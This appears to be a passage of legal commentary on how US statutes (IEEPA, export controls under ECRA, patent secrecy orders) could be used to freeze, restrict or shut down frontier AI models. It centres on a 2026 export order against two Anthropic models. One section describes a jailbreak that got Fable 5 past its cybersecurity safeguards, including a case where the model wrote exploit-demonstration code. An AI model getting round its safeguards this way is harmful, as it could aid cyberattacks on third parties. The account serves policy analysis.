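The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, from which IEEPA descends, gives the president a broader power to take ownership of foreign property. Under section 5(b) (text at OpenJurist), the property of any foreign country or national "shall vest" on the president's terms. The owner does not have to be an enemy, so in principle the president could take shares held by an allied country's investors. But since 1977, new uses of the section have required a state of war, and Congress last declared war in 1942.

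The government has used that older power to take over an American company. In 1942 it took nearly all the stock of General Aniline & Film, a chemical and photographic company incorporated in Delaware, because it concluded that the German firm IG Farben was the real owner. The government chose the directors and controlled the business until it sold the shares in 1965. Officials could not do the same to OpenAI or Anthropic unless the United States were at war and foreigners held a majority of the company's voting power.

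### Weights and answers as "informational materials"

Even when there is a real foreign threat and a real foreign interest, IEEPA doesn't let the president block everything. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman, which barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Officials had been seizing magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994 Congress extended the protection to every format and medium, and added CD-ROMs to a list of examples that already included films and photographs.

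The rule had its biggest test in 2020, when Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department prohibited business dealings that the app needed, such as distribution in app stores and internet hosting. The government said it was regulating commerce between companies, not users' videos. Two federal judges blocked the plan for different reasons, and the difference would matter to an AI developer.

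In *Marland*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the prohibitions' effect and found that they indirectly regulated informational materials, whatever their purpose, because they would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with users abroad. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that purpose does matter, and that a regulation must have a protected activity as one of its objects, not merely affect it. The government still lost because it had written in its own documents that it wanted to stop Chinese propaganda and keep users' text, images and video from reaching China.

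Freezing an AI developer's property would cut off many foreign users from the text and images its model produces. The developer would have a strong claim under Beetlestone's approach. The government could do better under Nichols's if its records dealt only with hacking or theft and didn't object to what the model tells people. In the Pennsylvania case, the government warned that reading the exception broadly would ruin its power to freeze assets. Beetlestone replied that the exception applies to freezes as it does to any other order, but that some freezes might affect information too slightly to violate it.

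It is unclear whether a model's weights count as informational material. The developer can point out that weights are a data file, that the statute protects every format, and that software commonly came on CD-ROMs, which Congress listed. The House conference report on the 1994 change also said that embargoes may not restrict exports of information that the First Amendment protects. The government would reply that nobody reads weights to learn anything and that they make a machine work, so a court could see them as more like an engine part than a book.

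The model's answers look more like the examples in the statute because they consist of words and pictures, but the model composes them on request. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which concerned an engineer who sold software to Iranian companies, the appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a Treasury rule that denies protection to material not yet "fully created" at the time of the deal. The court read the rule as separating mass-produced works from custom work for a particular buyer. On that reading, a weights file that anyone can download has a better claim to protection than an answer written for one paying customer.

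The developer could resist this result in two ways. First, it could rely on Beetlestone's approach, which was to ask whether the government was shutting down a platform that very many people used to exchange information, rather than to examine TikTok's videos one by one. That approach might also protect a popular chatbot. Second, it could point out that the Philadelphia court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation of the law, which judges no longer have to do after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Nichols had already rejected the Treasury rule in 2020 as inconsistent with the statute.

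A separate clause protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. It helped TikTok because Nichols counted only value transferred between the people communicating, not what the platform earned. A chatbot developer's position is different because its users communicate with the developer's own product, and many pay to do so.

The Berman Amendment also has an exception for some exports that the government controls for reasons such as nonproliferation, and for acts that the espionage laws forbid. Part of the exception refers to an export law that Congress has since repealed, so lawyers could argue about how it applies today. If the exception covers controls on model weights, the developer would lose much of the amendment's protection for them.

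President Biden withdrew the TikTok ban in 2021 while the government's appeals were pending, so no appeals court settled the disagreement between the two judges. The government had complained that the rulings would create an "IEEPA-free zone". Jeydel and Egan (2021) called Beetlestone's injunction extraordinary in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 that named TikTok's owner, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

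### Software as property

The Treasury can block only things that count as property, and some software does not. It imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin, because North Korean hackers and others used the service to launder money. Part of the service consisted of "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on a public network. Their creators had permanently given up the ability to change them.

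In November 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury could not block these Tornado Cash programs. The court held that they were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)). The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

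The ruling gives little help to a developer that keeps its weights secret. It uses guards, passwords and trade secret law to exclude everyone else, so its weights meet the court's test for property. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* similarly says that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to cryptocurrency groups that keep some control of their networks.

A model whose developer has published the weights is closer to Tornado Cash. Thousands of people may have copies, and the developer has no practical way to stop them from running the model. The comparison is inexact because the developer may still claim copyright or impose license terms, while the creators of the smart contracts had given up all control. Even so, the Treasury could use a blocking order to freeze the developer's bank accounts, but this would do little to stop other people from running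 their copies.

### Blocking orders after the tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had used two emergencies, over drug trafficking and trade deficits, to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. He relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of property.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for all six justices in the majority on the meaning of the statute. He reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that IEEPA's list of verbs does not mention duties or tariffs. The government could not identify another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The majority also gave weight to the fact that no president had read IEEPA to authorize tariffs in almost fifty years.

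Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Roberts saw no exception for emergency laws, and he refused to make one for tariffs because they affect foreign affairs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer. Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. Dorsey's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* therefore describes the major questions part as non-precedential. The doctrine still binds lower courts because of earlier cases, but no majority of the Court has said how it applies to IEEPA.

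The ruling leaves ordinary blocking orders intact. Congress named blocking and prohibition in the statute, and presidents have used them regularly. The majority cited a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as an example of a proper use of the Act. A government lawyer defending a freeze on a developer could add that the Supreme Court relied heavily on Congress's control of taxes, which a freeze does not involve, and that it expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

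The majority described the purpose of the nine verbs as "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which is the most useful passage for the company. A developer with customers abroad is engaged in foreign commerce, so the government can probably restrict those sales. It would be much harder to justify freezing the whole American business because a foreign fund owns a few percent of the shares. That would be a new use of an old law with very large economic effects, and the three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would be suspicious of it. Kagan's group might be too. They said they did not need the doctrine, but Gorsuch remarked that the method they presented as ordinary looked remarkably like it, because it gave weight to the novelty and size of the claimed power.

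The decision also limits what the Treasury could charge for a license. The government had argued that a president who may forbid imports altogether may also take milder steps, such as taxing them. The majority answered that raising revenue is different in kind from the powers in the Act. A license that required a blocked developer to pay a share of its sales would be open to the same objection, even if the Treasury called the payment voluntary.

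## Stopping a model with an export control order

The Commerce Department can control an export without a declared emergency or a foreign interest in the property, both of which the president needs to freeze a developer's property under IEEPA. In June 2026, the department used that power to take two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control statutes, ECRA has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

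### What counts as an export

The Act's reach depends on a few definitions in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). An "item" is a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Exporting an item means sending it out of the United States in any manner, whether by ship or by email, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export because the law treats it, even if it happens in a conversation in a California office, as a shipment to the foreign person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, so an engineer with a green card does not count.

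The secretary of commerce exercises these powers through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which keeps a list of controlled items in its Export Administration Regulations. BIS can also notify a single company, in an is-informed letter, that it needs a license to export a named item, even if the item is not on the list. The duty begins when the letter arrives. BIS does not publish these letters. It has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, and a public rule often follows.

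The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments. Congress exempted almost everything done under ECRA from that requirement, and also from the part of the Act that people normally use to sue agencies. The exemption lets the government act quickly, without publishing a draft rule that would give buyers time to stock up. A company that disobeys faces a civil fine of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum criminal penalties for a willful violation are the same as under IEEPA.

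### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing software flaws. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

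Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Within about a day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic.

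The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

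American customers did not need a license. Lutnick's letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but under ECRA that phrase means a change of user inside a foreign country, not a sale between Americans. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the two models.

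Technical staff from the company met Commerce officials on June 15. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for his legal basis, his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. Rep. Liccardo's office has the letter on its website as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the order, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights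 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments.

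### The Legion LegalTech suit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so they were foreign persons under the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it would seek an injunction while the case went on.

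Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including ECRA and IEEPA, and invoked the major questions doctrine. Anthropic was not a party and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a quick resolution, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no judge ruled on its arguments.

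### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon found one but disagree about how serious it was.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's account on June 13. He said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused officials' request to fix it or pull the model because he did not think the risk was serious. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a reluctant last resort. Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected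 that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic's later review of Amazon's report added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless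 coding requests more often.

Anthropic's technical case is better supported, although much of the evidence comes from its own tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government has not published a rebuttal. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the company's history of the episode does not address Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to act before the letter. A court might not have needed to resolve either point, because an official can lawfully worry about a risk that other models pose too. However, Congress wrote in ECRA that controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources, and Anthropic could have cited its result for Kimi to argue this.

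### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of ECRA. It requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a license to export. An is-informed letter is therefore one of the tools Congress had in mind. FindLaw's June 2026 copy of the section has the same wording as the 2021 edition of the Code.

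But the section applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires several departments to identify the technology together through a process that includes a public comment period. Fable 5 was three days old when the letter arrived, too new to have gone through a comment period. The government would have to show that it had already identified a wider category, such as models with advanced hacking skills. The four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process.

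A government lawyer could make two arguments for imposing interim controls without waiting for comments, but neither fits the text of ECRA well. The first is that "interim" means while the process is still running, because a control that has to wait for comments cannot meet an urgent threat. But the interim controls are a means of restricting technology that officials have already identified. The second is that ECRA has a general exemption from public rulemaking. That exemption covers duties under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas this comment period comes from ECRA itself.

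The other provision is a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b). It lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or support a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea among these countries. The named users include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

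The government has a reasonable factual case. A model that is very good at finding software flaws would be useful to the GRU, and Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has some basis in the public record. BIS has to find a risk but doesn't have to prove that a spy has used the model. Spies can also hide behind accounts in friendly countries, which supports a rule that covers more than the listed countries.

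The order went much further than that argument supports. It covered every foreign person, and it is hard to call all exports of a product "specific exports". BIS also reviews license applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for the GRU but not for a Canadian programmer at a legal software company. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

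Commerce might have a stronger case under section 4813(a)(15) of title 50, a general power to inform companies individually that they need a license to export. It is not limited to a list of countries and does not require officials to identify the technology first. The House members asked whether Lutnick was also relying on it. This power still applies only to exports, so the government would have to say what Anthropic was exporting.

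### The weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) argues that export law fits a model's weights better than anything else about the model, because the weights are the technology itself. A developer that emailed its weights to a laboratory in London or loaded them onto a server in Tokyo would be sending an item out of the United States. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but the government can still use an is-informed letter to require a license for an item that is not on the list.

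Lawyers can still disagree about whether a weights file is technology or software under the regulations. To count as technology, it has to be "required" for developing, producing or using something else that BIS controls, and Mayer Brown points out that the June letter did not name any such thing. If the file is software, sending it abroad is still an export, but showing it to a foreign engineer in San Francisco might not be, because the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs and a person can barely read, which fairly describes a weights file. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* nevertheless concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

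An export control on the weights alone would not have shut down Fable 5, because customers never receive the weights. It would have required Anthropic to get a license before putting the model in a foreign data center or giving foreign staff access to the weights.

The regulations don't cover published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used this exclusion to escape an order. The argument seems weak for a company that sells access to a model and keeps its weights secret. It is much stronger for a developer that has already put its weights online for anyone to download, though by then an order would achieve little.

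### The answers

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for building equipment that needs an export license, the answer may need a license too. This theory avoids the hardest problem with remote access because the answer itself is sent to the user.

But the theory covers very few answers. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with controlled equipment, and information that is already public generally falls outside the regulations. To justify a ban on every answer, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and that argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick also named the two models rather than any category of answer, and did not specify what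 controlled items the answers might help someone build.

### Remote access

The June order shut down the service by treating remote access as an export, and that interpretation is the order's weakest point legally. The model stays on a server in the United States, and a user in Toronto who sends it a question does not see its weights or source code.

Commerce had long held that this kind of use is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions under which letting someone use cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code passes to them. The 2009 opinion dealt with rented computing power, the 2011 opinion with a cloud company's foreign staff, and the 2014 opinion with software that customers used without downloading it. All three were still on the BIS website in late June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is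 not a release, because it does not reveal anything.

An agency can change its interpretation of a regulation, and advisory opinions do not bind a court. But the Supreme Court said in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that judges should not defer to a new interpretation that causes unfair surprise. Cloud companies had built their businesses on the old interpretation for more than a decade, and Anthropic learned of the new one on a Friday evening.

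The government's best argument is that unlimited access to a model's answers eventually amounts to access to the technology, because of distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. A rival can copy some of the model's abilities this way without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models.

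The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. Skilled engineers can slowly and inefficiently recover something like the source code from object code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation should not either. The comparison is good but incomplete, because the object-code exclusion applies only inside the country, and sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. Even so, distillation produces a new model with different weights, and it takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks. The distillation argument could support limits on suspicious accounts more easily than a ban on all foreigners.

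The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the order. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority. A government lawyer could respond that one chamber's vote is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and that legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law. These objections are fair, but the bill, the three opinions and the wording of the statute all support the company's position.

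Commerce has a narrower power that does not require an export. ECRA lets the government regulate Americans' activities related to foreign military intelligence services. BIS used this power in a January 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, which applies even when the item involved is not covered by the regulations. The government could probably use this power to forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU through remote access, but it could not use it to cut off a hospital in France.

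### Foreign staff inside the company

The June order also applied to Anthropic's own employees. Foreign citizens on work visas could no longer use the two models, even in the United States, though US citizens and green card holders could. The visa holders had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until Lutnick's second letter exempted them. Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

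Deemed-export rules normally distinguish between countries, but Lutnick's letter did not. The regulations treat a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Canadian engineer may need no license where a Chinese engineer does.

The government's legal case also depends on what an employee does. An engineer who works with the weights or the training code probably receives controlled technology, if the model is a controlled item. An employee who only types questions into Fable 5 receives the same thing as a customer, and the same arguments about remote access apply to both. A carefully drafted order could therefore keep foreign engineers away from the files without stopping foreign staff from using the product. That would still seriously harm a frontier developer, since many of the people who train its models may be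 foreign citizens.

### Code, weights and free speech

A developer could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export license. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, 2 to 1.

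The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, so the license requirement was a prior restraint. It found the restraint unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to adequate court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt things. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning, but it does not bind any court.

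Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also makes computers perform tasks, so the government may regulate it more easily than a pamphlet. Officials must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

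Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program was, because a training process sets their billions of numbers automatically and nobody writes them line by line. The government could also argue, as it would under IEEPA, that weights are more like an engine part than a book. Bernstein's victory covered only source code, and the panel expressly left object code aside. A court could reasonably find that controlling the export of a weights file does not raise a First Amendment question.

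The developer could reply that the weights reflect many human choices about what the model should know and how it should behave. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which resembles the exchange of ideas in *Junger*. This reply is strongest for a developer that wants to release its weights openly and weak for one that guards them as a trade secret. A developer that keeps its weights secret would also undermine its claim that they express anything if it argued that foreign staff may handle them because they are unreadable, like object code.

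A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, but courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects those answers. In a 2025 case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that its output was speech. Customers have a separate argument even if the model is not a speaker, because the Constitution also protects Americans' right to receive information, including from abroad. ECRA also carries over the exemption for informational materials, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats export control law as lacking that limit.

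If a court applied the First Amendment, the June letter would have much the same faults as the license scheme in *Bernstein*. Lutnick announced no standard, set no end date and provided no way to seek judicial review. The government would argue that it was restricting a hacking ability, not an opinion, and its public complaints about Fable 5 are consistent with that. Judges also tend to defer to the executive branch on exports. Cremean (2026), in a law journal article on ECRA and AI, argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions in this field.

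### What an export order cannot do

The government can use an export order to stop foreigners from getting a model, and a developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to cut off everyone. If it could verify nationality, it could keep serving Americans, and its American engineers could keep training the next model. ECRA does not provide for compensating the company for lost business.

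The order does not force anyone to work, but Commerce can attach conditions to a license, and Anthropic had a strong reason to make concessions to get its models back. It promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power for research. Lutnick's list of approved partners was more restrictive than ECRA itself. The Act does not require a license to supply an American company that has no foreign employees, yet for four days only organizations that Commerce had approved could use Mythos 5. If Anthropic had refused every condition, the law would only have let Commerce keep the license requirement in place, not order engineers to write a new filter or retrain the model.

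An export order also does not transfer ownership. ECRA lets officials detain or seize an item that someone is about to export illegally, and a person convicted of a willful violation forfeits the item and property used in the crime. A developer that secretly shipped its weights abroad could therefore lose them, and perhaps the servers too. A company that obeys the law does not face these penalties. Anthropic could have complied in full by leaving both models switched off indefinitely, and the order would not have given the government any right to run them.

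## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, authorizes secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor who has applied for a patent from describing the invention to anyone without permission. These orders are stricter than export control orders, which can keep a model away from foreigners but still let the developer explain its methods to other Americans.

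Patent law creates the problem the 1951 Act is meant to solve, because an applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the Patent Office eventually publishes that description. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) traces the first secrecy orders to the First World War. Congress allowed them in peacetime in 1940. It passed the 1951 Act partly because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the orders left over from the Second World War.

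### From filing to secrecy

Patent Office examiners with security clearances compare every patent application, even a provisional one, with lists of sensitive technology that defense agencies supply. The most recent list the public can read dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released a 2009 version with almost everything blacked out, so a frontier developer seeking to patent a new way to train models to find software flaws could not check in advance whether its method is on the list.

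The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* lets defense agencies inspect a patent application if the commissioner for patents thinks publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If an agency head then concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental", the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The process is shorter when the government has a property interest in the invention, as it may when a developer did the work under a Pentagon contract. The agency concerned then needs to find only that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

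The commissioner cannot overrule the agency. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), still the fullest official study of the Act, criticized this standard as subjective. To classify a government document at the time, officials had to be able to show that they could reasonably expect its release to cause damage. The committee also found that the Pentagon had delegated the decision far down the ranks. Even so, agencies were selective. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 and issued 243 orders, 200 of which covered applications that already carried classification markings.

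An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it every year without limit. An order issued or in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end. An order issued or in force during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's Korean War emergency kept thousands of orders in force without review until March 1979.

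Dozens of national emergencies are in force, yet the Patent Office still treats a secrecy order as lasting one year, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*. This is probably because a president must name each emergency power before using it. A president who declared an emergency over AI could name section 181, which would relieve the agencies of the yearly review.

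### Permits, appeals and penalties

The developer could ask for permission to tell particular people. The U.S. Patent Office's old *Permit A* form let recipients discuss an invention with people they knew to be officially concerned with the subject, if they took reasonable precautions. There are now three types of order (Federal Register, 2025). The mildest, Type 1, covers export-controlled technology and lets the applicant file in certain allied countries, such as Britain.

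To get the order lifted, the developer would first petition the commissioner and then appeal to the secretary of commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the agency dropped the order before the secretary decided. The appeal is hard to argue because the applicant may not know what worried the agency. The Patent Office told the House committee that an order covers the invention's subject matter and survives even if the applicant abandons the application.

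Congress set the maximum penalty for willful disclosure at two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term could worry its engineers. The commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the company forfeits its patent and any claim against the government over the invention.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures for the five fiscal years to September 2024.

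| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in force for fiscal 2025 and 18 new ones on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since, lists 102 new orders and 30 rescissions for fiscal 2025, which fits both totals.

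None of these figures breaks down the orders by technology. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) notes that most affected inventions seem to have military uses, but that nobody outside the government knows the current criteria. No order on an AI model or a training method is publicly known. Breaking Silence Press' *Volume 1*, a self-published work critical of the Act, asserts that AI patents are entering the "suppression pipeline", but this claim can't be checked against the yearly counts. The best-documented orders on inventions close to software are almost fifty years old.

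### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device based on advanced mathematics. The university system's patent foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order by mail. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had requested it. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

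Davida could not easily have obeyed the order, because he had put some of the material in a grant proposal and his department may have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have involved his colleagues. The university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation for help, newspapers reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

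At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler for telephone and radio calls, invented by Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller. Time magazine put its price at about $100, far less than similar devices. It also reported that the inventors had refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work.

NSA officials disagreed about whether the scrambler was worth suppressing. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an agency history showing that the research and communications-security directorates opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that many public systems already used the same technique, spread spectrum, which distributes a signal over many radio frequencies. The operations directorate wanted the order anyway. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans'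 privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order that October. The inventors received their patent in February 1980.

The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later told Congress that the Davida order was a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed. He blamed "inadequate Government attention" to how officials applied the law and did not think the law itself was faulty. He said he had decided the scrambler case quickly, choosing between two camps. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that both cases drew formal protests and wide press coverage. No court ruled on either order.

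Publicity probably helped these inventors more than the appeal process could have. They could publicize the orders because the Act forbids disclosing the invention but does not mention disclosing that an order exists. Inman also remarked that if Davida had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The Act therefore mainly restricts people who apply for a patent before they publish.

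### Claims for compensation

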